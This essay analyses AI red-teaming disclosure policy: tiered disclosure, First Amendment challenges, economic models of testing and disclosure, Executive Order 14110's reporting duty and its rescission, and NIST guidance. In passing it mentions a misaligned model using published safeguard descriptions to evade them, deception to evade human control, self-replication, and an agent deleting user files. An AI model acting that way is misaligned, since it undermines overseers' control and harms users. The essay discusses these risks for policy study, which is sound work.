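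It is less clear that developers need a law to learn from one another's failures. A company that shares its failures helps its rivals and may get nothing back. To address this without compulsion, Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute reports should receive them. This might work for the companies that join, but it would do nothing about a developer that prefers to learn alone, and the hospital would still learn nothing.

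### Findings that help attackers

Developers give the risk of informing attackers as a main reason for keeping red-team results confidential. Software has the same problem, because a public notice lets attackers work out the flaw before every user has installed the update. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release models with dangerous uses, concludes that as AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers will find them with or without disclosure, and the defender's only remaining head start will be access to a newer model.

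If that is right, secrecy about software flaws protects less than it used to. The same reasoning applies fairly well to jailbreaks, because an attacker can try thousands of prompts and see at once which ones work. It applies poorly to biology, where an expert's record of which steps in a model's answer were correct would save an attacker laboratory work that cheaper computing does not replace.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds two less familiar risks of disclosure. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might read a published description of its own safeguards and use it to evade them. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may feel they have to speed up their own research.

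The usual reply is tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. The first three rows below follow Kolt and colleagues' scheme, and the last follows the paper on internal deployments.

| Reader | What the reader would receive |
|---|---|
| Government | Red-team results, evidence of dangerous abilities, incidents, safeguards, and details of current and planned training runs |
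| Developers that report their own findings | Risks, incidents and safeguards, without commercially sensitive details of training |
| Vetted independent experts | Much the same as the participating developers |
| The public | A high-level or redacted summary, sometimes after a delay |

Tiered disclosure deals with the danger of attackers better than with the problem of who sorts the information. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model refuse harmful requests is both a safeguard that rivals should learn about and a trade secret. Whoever classifies the information also decides who can read it, so a company that classifies its own results could label an embarrassing one as sensitive.

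Setting redaction rules in advance would narrow companies' discretion over what to redact. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to fix their criteria before they know the results. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer remove only narrowly defined sensitive material from an outside assessor's report. The assessor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a deletion affects the conclusions.

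Tiered disclosure does not remove the developer's fear of embarrassment, because a regulator who reads the full file may still dislike what is in it. In the paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a company is better off finding a dangerous practice before it causes an incident. That is true for the company in the long run, but the manager who has to approve the report may care more about the next launch.

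### Paperwork, false comfort and cost

A duty to report can also produce uninformative reports, especially for red-teaming, because the results depend so much on who does it. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) describes an experiment on bias against women in which several red teams attacked the same candidate models and scored how toxic the answers were. How fair each model appeared depended on the technique the red team chose. High-level standards gave no clear guidance on how to red-team, so the developer could choose which method's results to report.

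If the law required only that developers report "red-team results", a developer could comply in full by hiring a weak team and publishing its reassuring findings. A regulator or customer who trusted the report would be worse informed than one who had received no report and stayed suspicious.

Supporters answer that even a poor report leaves a record that outsiders can compare with the company's later claims, and that a company may take more care when it expects scrutiny. To support the claim about care, Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on internal deployments, cite a 2005 finding that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit. This evidence is suggestive at best, because red-team reports, unlike audits, usually have no criteria.

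Reporting burdens small firms most because they have fewer people to share the work. *Regulating Product Communication*, an economics paper, cites Bushee and Leuz's 2005 study of American over-the-counter share markets, where disclosure rules raised costs so much that smaller firms left. Policymakers have mostly dealt with this by exempting small developers. The 2023 US executive order, for instance, initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. A developer that can pay for the larger amount of computing can also pay for a report. But the exemption applies to a small firm whatever its model can do.

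How often companies report also matters, since a company may use a model internally for months and keep changing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They doubt that this would burden the leading companies, which already publish such scores at release. Expert red-teaming, which matters most here, is much slower and more expensive than rerunning a benchmark, so the same timetable would be harder to meet.

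### Compelled speech in US law

An American law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what a speaker says, and few laws survive it. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. The mildest standard, named after the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* case, allows the government to compel statements that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

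The outcome often depends on which standard the judge picks, and judges have become less willing to pick the most lenient one. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech, and another that made online services assess the risks they posed to children. But in 2019 it upheld a city ordinance that made shops warn buyers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

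The first AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech because they help the public choose between models. Bernal still applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case.

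The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's argument at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the state laws on safety reporting, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

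Not all free-speech advocates side with the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting California's law, arguing that AI companies hold a monopoly on information about their systems and that transparency laws help people make decisions as consumers and citizens (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

A recent ruling on climate reports is the best available hint of how courts would treat compulsory disclosure of red-team results. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked compulsory reports on supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). An attack success rate from a developer's own test looks like the emissions reports the court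 allowed, while an opinion on whether the model could cause a catastrophe looks like the financial-risk reports it blocked. The match is imperfect because someone must judge which answers count as harmful before the rate can be calculated.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, to tie them to products that people buy or use, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A law that followed this advice would be easier to defend in court but somewhat less useful, because outsiders most want to know whether the developer thinks the model is safe to release, and why.

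### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Economists have studied a general version of the problem since the early 1980s. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks whether a seller who may keep quiet, but may not lie, will hide poor quality. Suppose the label on a box reads "at least six apples". Buyers will conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the label is blank, they will assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. On this reasoning, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

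Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. A wary buyer wonders which charts the salesman chose not to show. The same wariness is appropriate when a system card reports a large improvement on one internal benchmark.

Unlike Grossman's seller, who already knows how many apples are in the box, an AI developer has to pay for red-teaming to find out what its model will do, and it can decide not to. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that, paradoxically, a seller with this choice will test and disclose unless the law makes disclosure mandatory.

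A numerical example shows why. Buyers will pay 100 for a model they know is safe, 20 for one they know is unsafe and 60 for one that nobody has tested. A model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a test costs 10. Testing is free in Matthews and Postlewaite's analysis, but a small cost makes the result clearer.

Suppose first that the company must publish any test result it has but need not test. If it tests, it earns 100 or 20 with equal probability, an average of 50 after the cost of testing. If it does not test, buyers know it is not hiding a bad result and pay 60, so the company does not test.

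If the company may instead keep results to itself, it can test, publish a good result and hide a bad one. While buyers still pay 60 for a silent company's model, this earns an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 70, which is more than the 60 it earns without testing. Buyers eventually realize that the company hides bad results, so they treat silence as failure and pay only 20. Testing then earns 50, compared with 20 for not testing, so the company still tests.

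| Rule | Price after silence | Profit if it tests | Profit if it does not | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure compulsory, testing optional | 60 | 50 | 60 | No test |
| Both optional, buyers trust silence | 60 | 70 | 60 | Test |
| Both optional, buyers distrust silence | 20 | 50 | 20 | Test |
| Both compulsory | None | 50 | Illegal | Test |

The company ends up with 50 when it may hide test results and 60 when the law requires it to disclose them. The requirement helps because only then can the company convince buyers that it isn't hiding a bad result when it reports none. The outcome also depends on the cost of the test. When disclosure is optional, a test is worth 20 to the company if buyers trust its silence and 40 if they don't. If the test costs 30, the company tests only if buyers already expect it to.

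In this example, buyers eventually recognize every failure by the company's silence. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain why they might not. Testing costs some firms more than others, and buyers cannot tell a firm that never tested from one that tested and hid the result. Suppose 50 of 100 companies find testing too expensive, while the other 50 test, and 25 of them pass and publish. The silent group then consists of 50 untested models worth 60 each and 25 failures worth 20 each, so buyers pay the average, about 47. Failures sell for more than they are worth, and untested models for less. Testing is still profitable for the 50 companies that do it, since they earn about 63 on average.

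Compulsory disclosure would stop these companies from testing, and buyers would learn nothing about any of the 100. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose only reduces testing, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. Even then, firms will probably test too little. With a straight-line demand curve, a test is worth exactly half as much to a firm under the duty as it is to society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, but firms then hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, and they found no simple condition that determines which one is.

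### Where frontier models break the example

The example works only if buyers read the results and draw the right conclusion from silence. Customers would have had to treat GPT-4.1's missing system card as a sign that something was wrong with the model. Somebody must also be able to verify the results. Grossman contrasts a claim that anyone can check, such as the number of oranges in a box, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. An escape rate from a private sandbox falls between the two. Polinsky and Shavell suppose that a reputable independent body could vouch for a firm's tests, and that the state could use subpoenas and sworn testimony to find out whether a firm had tested at all. Some lawyers advise companies to run red-teaming under legal privilege, which would make that harder to find out.

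The main economic argument for leaving disclosure voluntary depends most on the assumption that the harm falls on buyers, which fails for the gravest risks of frontier models. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft contracts loses nothing directly if the same chatbot helps a stranger make a weapon. Suppose that buyers therefore pay 100 whether or not the model is safe for outsiders. A test that costs the company 10 then gains it nothing, whether disclosure is compulsory or optional. Customers no longer take silence as a warning, so they give the company no reason to disclose voluntarily.

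Suppose also that an unsafe model does 200 worth of harm to outsiders. Releasing the model untested creates 100 of value for buyers and an expected 100 of harm, for a net benefit of zero. Testing it, and holding it back if it fails, creates a net benefit of 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40. Society gains 40 from the test, but the company's income falls from 100 to 40. If the company publishes a failed test and releases the model anyway, the 10 spent on the test is wasted. The information is valuable when it leads the company, a regulator or a court to repair the model or stop the release.

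Companies do test their models, partly because some harms reach their own customers, as when an AI agent deletes a user's files. Their staff may also care about harm to strangers, and a disaster would ruin the company's reputation. Liability could add a financial reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, voluntary and compulsory disclosure lead to the same result, because buyers no longer need to worry about the risk and the firm wants to know its own costs. But an AI developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and it can argue in court that the attacker was to blame. If a firm is liable only when it fails to take reasonable care, Polinsky and Shavell's original problem returns.

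A duty to test deals with the problem directly. Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also make them disclose what they learn, because disclosure would then not deter testing. The last row of the table describes this case. Real regulators know less than perfect regulation would require. US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't require them to test for a heavier one or to check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose their mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not measure how poisonous the smoke is.

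These rules are incomplete, but they specify what a maker has to do. A law that only required developers to "red-team" their models would be much less specific, and a company could comply with so few attempts that a rare failure would probably never show up. Legislators also cannot count on companies to choose demanding tests themselves. *Test Design*, an economic study of certification, predicts that simple pass-or-fail certificates will dominate the market when sellers decide what information to provide, and that a public planner could do better by raising the standard. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards for AI.

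A rule that requires developers to disclose red-team results would also have to require them to do the testing, and to define what counts as adequate testing. The definition would have to cover at least the harms to look for, the testers' skill and independence, their access to versions of the model without safeguards, the number of attempts, and how long before release testing must finish.

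## Executive Order 14110 and the first duty to report results

Executive Order 14110 created the first American rule requiring developers to report red-team results, though it did not require them to do any red-teaming. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, three months after the first seven companies made their voluntary commitments. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can place a duty on private companies only where Congress has given the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, and ordered the Secretary of Commerce to use it to collect the reports.

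### Which tests and which models

Section 3(d) of the order (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as structured testing meant to uncover an AI system's flaws and weak points. The testing often takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. Dedicated "red teams" most often carry it out, using adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

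The words "often" and "most often" in the order's definition of red-teaming describe usual practice and exclude nothing. A program that sends a fixed list of harmful requests to a model is a structured effort to find flaws, so it arguably counts as red-teaming, even though most testers would call it a benchmark. An engineer who happens to find a jailbreak during other work arguably has nothing to report, because the discovery didn't come from a structured effort. The definition sets no minimum for the testers' skill, independence or hours.

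Section 3(k) defines the models that the order was meant to reach, which it calls dual-use foundation models. Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and it is useful in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

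- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. A model that refuses every request about pathogens still qualifies if it contains the knowledge and someone could extract it. This makes sense because attackers get past refusals, and anyone who steals a model's weights can train the refusals away.

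But a developer often has to test a model to find out whether it has such abilities. A company that had done no red-teaming could truthfully say it did not know whether its model fell under section 3(k). The order therefore needed a second criterion that a developer could check without testing the model, and it used the amount of computing power that goes into training.

### Counting operations

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, but it is probably because a specialised model can become useful for designing a pathogen with far less computing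 than a general chatbot needs.

The lower threshold fits badly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k). A model trained only on DNA may have fewer than tens of billions of parameters and only one use, so it could exceed the threshold without meeting the definition. The order covers "any model" above the threshold until Commerce decides otherwise, which suggests that the threshold was meant to override the definition.

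Owners of large computing clusters also had to report those clusters if they could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in 11.6 days and 10^23 in about 17 minutes. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so training takes longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) used this arithmetic to suggest that 10^19 might be a better threshold for clusters. A cluster of that size would need about 116 days to reach the 10^26 operations at which a model had to be reported.

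Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how one counts operations. Chips that train AI models mostly multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and Commerce's 2024 proposal counted each such step as two operations. A developer whose chips performed 6 × 10^25 of these steps would therefore have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. If each step had counted once, the same model would have been 40% below it.

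Computing power is easy to measure and the developer knows it in advance, but it is a rough guide to danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation at the think tank ITIF asked for thresholds based on performance, and noted that draft guidelines from another part of Commerce already recommended judging a model by its capabilities. A performance threshold would catch an efficient model with dangerous abilities that a computing threshold misses. It would also bring back the problem with section 3(k), because a model's performance is unknown until someone tests it.

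### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to give the government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis". The first was about their training activities and how they protected that training from sophisticated threats. The second was about who held the model's weights and how the company secured them. The third, in paragraph (C), was red-team results and a description of what the company had done in response, such as mitigations to improve those results or strengthen the model's security.

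Paragraph (C) tied the results to guidance on red-teaming that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes mostly voluntary technical standards, still had to produce. Until it did, a company's account had to include its results on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors, such as terrorists, to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
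- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself

The interim list resembles the one in the companies' July commitments, but it omits societal risks and chemical and radiological weapons. It is also narrower than the order's own definition of a dual-use model in section 3(k), which would cover a model that gave real help with a nerve agent and includes deception as its third example.

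The interim sentence covers only testing "that the company has conducted". A developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself therefore had nothing to report under the fourth heading and broke no rule, and one that had asked only five questions about biology could report just those answers. The sentence about NIST's guidance is less clear. It refers to a model's performance in "relevant" tests based on that guidance, and a later Commerce Secretary might have tried to read a duty to test into it, but the text does not expressly create one. The order thus left in place an incentive to test less, which economists had identified in the 1980s, though a confidential report to the government does not frighten customers as a published one can.

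Public accounts overstated what the order required. The White House's same-day fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said that developers "must share the results of all red-team safety tests", but the interim list leaves out tests on bias, privacy and chemical weapons. Good Morning America's *Biden Executive Order Imposes New Rules for AI* went further, saying that companies "must conduct safety tests".

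The fact sheet also presented the measures as a way to make systems safe "before companies make them public". But Section 4.2 set no deadline tied to a release and gave the Commerce Department no power to delay one.

### The Defense Production Act and the survey of January 2024

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, energy and space. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that surveys defence-related industries.

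The Bureau therefore had to explain what a chatbot's red-team results have to do with defence, and did so in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI models, and more powerful models could improve their products. The government so needs to know whether such models will be available, whether they are reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It must also prepare for adversaries who use such models. Results on biological weapons and hacking matter most for this purpose, because they could show where the country needs new defences or better protection against theft.

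Biden had given Commerce 90 days, which ran out on 28 January 2024. On 26 January the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that companies would have to share "the safety data" with the department for review, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. She did not say what the government might do after the review.

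On 29 January, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. It said developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" vital information, "especially AI safety test results". By September, the Commerce Department was describing the survey used to collect this information more modestly, as a "pilot", in the Bureau of Industry and Security press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

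No public account appears to name the companies that answered or to describe what they reported. The law makes such answers confidential, so the lack of public accounts does not mean that companies ignored the survey. The government probably received few red-team results on models above the threshold. In September 2024 the Bureau wrote that 10^26 operations "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". The answers may have been mostly training plans, security measures and lists of computing clusters, perhaps with results for smaller models that the Bureau also considered potentially dangerous.

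### The rule that Commerce proposed

A single survey could not provide reports "on an ongoing basis", so on 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent rule and gave the public a month to comment. A company would have to notify the Bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. The same would apply to large computing clusters. A separate survey would cover biological models above the lower threshold.

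| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of training runs and clusters, including plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to the Bureau's detailed questions | 30 days after the company receives them |
| Corrections to an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after the Bureau asks |
| Answers to questions of clarification | 7 days, or longer if the Bureau agrees |
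| Statement that there is nothing to report | Each of the next seven quarters after the last reported activity |

Under the proposal, a company would first notify the Bureau in a short email, then provide its red-team results when it answered the Bureau's questions. The Bureau would have to ask how any covered model had performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" and what measures the company had taken in response. It could also ask for any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The Bureau included the four subjects from the executive order in its introduction to the proposal but not in the rule itself.

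This timetable would not guarantee that results reached the government before a model's release. For example, a company could answer its July questions by mid-August, finish red-teaming at the end of August and release the model in early September. Its next notice would be due on 15 October and its answers in mid-November, about ten weeks after the release.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), if a company failed to report, the government could compel it to produce the information, and the company could face criminal prosecution. The Bureau promised to keep the answers confidential under section 705(d) of the Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. Under this rule, customers and independent researchers would learn nothing from the reports.

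The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them large and well funded, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly 83 on each quarterly report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) treated 333 hours as the maximum for each company, but it is the minimum that the estimate implies. With five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each.

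### What the comments asked for

Much of the industry's opposition was to quarterly reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports, because its members thought the Bureau had underestimated the work of coordinating engineers, red-teamers, business forecasters and lawyers. The trade association CCIA (2024) preferred reports once or twice a year, and doubted that the Bureau could review so much material every quarter.

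Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the principle of compulsory reporting. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, summarises their comments. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to limit how it used that information.

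Supporters of the rule thought it should require more information about the tests. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) noted that the Bureau had dropped the four subjects and the link to NIST's guidance from the rule's text, and asked it to restore both. METR, the successor to the ARC team that tested GPT-4, also found a problem in the wording. The rule covered measures to "improve performance on these red-team tests", but a higher score is worse on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

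METR also listed measurements the Bureau could request, including attack success rates and trials comparing people working with and without a model. For the trials, it wanted to know how much time participants had, how experienced they were, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. Without these details, an official could not tell whether a reassuring result was due to a weak test.

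The Future of Life Institute asked for the raw data. In its example, 100 biologists test a model, and on average it makes them 10% better at planning a weapon than they would be with other methods. That average could include ten experts who gained 20% and ten who gained nothing. An attacker needs only one person with the skill of the best ten, so a report that gives only the average leaves out the most important result. The institute also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, including their experience and any financial ties to the developer, and a report within a week of any unforeseen dangerous behaviour.

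None of this would help if the company's account was misleading, or if its staff disagreed about what a test had shown. The institute therefore proposed a confidential channel for employees, and IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested a voluntary one for staff and third parties. These proposals address the rule's weakest point, that the company being checked would write the only report. But they would not have closed the larger gap in the order, which did not require companies to run the tests.

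The reports would also be valuable to thieves. The Bureau planned to receive notices by email, and METR recommended end-to-end encryption, strict access controls and written guidelines on who else in government could see the information.

### The dispute over the legal basis

The most fundamental objection came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, which asked the Bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law, that AI is not an emergency, and that the rule would impose indefinite reporting and put proprietary information at risk. The group had made this case since the order appeared, and it sued for records about the decision to invoke the Act on the day the January survey went out (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024). Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024),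 in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, told Congress that the Act lacks checks and transparency requirements, and that recent administrations had used it for purposes unrelated to defence.

Bullock thinks the policy was open to criticism but the legal case against it was weak. Section 705 lets the president decide what information is "necessary or appropriate", and it does not limit surveys to emergencies or to a single occasion. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. The Bureau had also surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

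The gas and semiconductor cases are weaker precedents than they seem, because they rested on other sections of the Act. The 1994 survey is a closer precedent, but like other surveys under section 705, it was a one-off assessment of an industry. The new rule would have run indefinitely, a difference Bullock acknowledges, and its questions could have changed as the models did. Its purpose was also closer to monitoring safety than to measuring industrial capacity. A court could have found that the wording of the Act allowed the rule and still been uneasy about reading the Act so broadly.

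No court had to decide whether the rule was legally authorised. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the rule could bring a successful challenge, and none of the leading developers objected to compulsory reporting as such. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have settled the legal question and made the duty much harder for a new president to remove.

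### The rescission of January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised. He used Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's actions and included no reason specific to AI. In its opening section, he accused the previous administration of spreading unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical practices through the government.

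Trump gave his reasons relating to AI three days later in Executive Order 14179. He described existing policies as barriers to American innovation, called for AI systems free of ideological bias, and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. In a fact sheet, the White House added that Biden's order had imposed unnecessarily burdensome requirements that would stifle private companies and threaten American leadership in AI.

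The complaint about burden is at least arguable as a criticism of the whole order, which ran to more than 100 pages and gave tasks to many agencies, but it is much less persuasive about the red-team reports. The Bureau estimated that these would take a few rich companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the expense would be small compared with the cost of training one of the models. Neither of Trump's orders addressed whether the government had learned anything useful from the survey, and outsiders could not judge this because the answers were confidential.

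The proposed rule never took effect. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists the September 2024 proposal as its only document, with neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal. The legal power behind the proposal did not depend on Biden's order. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked to extend its general programme of compulsory industry surveys, still under section 705, with an estimated 28,000 respondents. But the president's instruction to use that power on AI developers was no longer in force. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) records that Trump issued his own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026.

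## How NIST has tried to define extensive pre-release testing

On the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House promised that NIST would set "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" before AI systems reached the public. Such standards could have made up for the order's largest gap, which was that it did not require developers to test. The order gave NIST a narrower task: section 4.1(a)(ii) required the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to establish "appropriate guidelines" within 270 days that would enable developers to red-team their models. That paragraph does not contain the words "rigorous" or "extensive," and guidelines of this kind do not require companies to test.

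By late 2026, NIST had finished one document that partly covers red-teaming. It had also published two drafts of a second, with about a page on red-teaming, and a draft of a third on benchmarks. None of them sets a minimum amount of testing.

### What a NIST guideline is and whom it binds

NIST does not license AI models, inspect developers or fine them. Any organisation may adopt, adapt or ignore its guidelines. They gain force only through others. Congress or a regulator can cite them in a rule, a government buyer can write them into a contract, and a lawyer can argue in court that a careful company would have followed them. The executive order gave NIST's red-teaming guidance some force by tying companies' reports to it once it existed.

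NIST develops these documents by asking for information, publishing a draft and revising it after public comment, sometimes more than once. Anyone may comment, including the companies whose conduct a guideline describes. NIST published its first draft on misuse of AI models on 26 July 2024, the last day of its 270-day deadline, and took comments until September. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the second draft came out on 15 January 2025 and its comment period ended on 15 March. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of the group's recommendations in the second draft.

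In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the think tank IAPS asked NIST to begin with guidance that defines and distinguishes the types of red-teaming, because practitioners use the word for many different techniques. It also asked NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", a realistic imitation of well-funded, patient and highly motivated attackers. NIST did not publish such a classification. In the glossary of its second draft on misuse, it repeated the executive order's broad definition of red-teaming almost word for word.

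### What a definition of "extensive" must fix

Suppose a law required "extensive red-teaming" and an inspector had to decide whether a company had done it. The inspector would need a rule on each of the following:

- the harms to look for, since a team that asks about nerve agents learns nothing about whether the model can copy itself
- the testers' skill, because a chemist and a hobbyist will get different things out of the same model
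- their access, which can range from the public product to a version without safeguards or the model's weights
- the elicitation effort, meaning how hard testers must work to bring out the model's full ability, for example with better prompts, added tools or further training
- the time they have, and how long before release they must finish
- the rule for counting a success, including who or what judges the answers
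- the testers' independence from the developer
- the content of the report

Practice varies widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals.

A standard could express some of the items as numbers. For example, if attempts are independent, a company's testers must make 299 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred gets past its safeguards, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. For fewer than one in a thousand, they need 2,995. This is only a rough guide, but it would at least rule out a campaign of twenty prompts. NIST's guidance on red-teaming contains no such number.

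### The Generative AI Profile

The finished document is NIST AI 600-1, the *Generative AI Profile*, which NIST also released on 26 July 2024. A neighbouring paragraph of the order had asked for it as a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to handling risks from AI. The profile lists twelve risks, including help with weapons, invented facts, harmful bias, breaches of privacy and damage to the environment, and about 200 suggested actions in response.

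Red-teaming is one of many methods in the Profile. NIST describes four kinds of team: members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, and people working with AI. It observes that the results depend on the team's background and expertise, and advises developers to analyse findings further before basing decisions on them. It also recommends that the people who run the exercises not be directly involved in building the model. Red-teamers later tried out the Profile at a public exercise in Arlington, Virginia.

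The Profile's list of harms is the longest that NIST has produced for this purpose. But a developer who followed it would still have to decide how much access to give testers, how many hours of testing to pay for, and what to count as a failure, so it works better as a list of things to consider than as a test plan.

### The two drafts on misuse

NIST gave the more demanding part of the task to its new U.S. AI Safety Institute, which released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024. In its list of work done under the order, NIST counted this draft towards the red-teaming guidelines, along with Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system.

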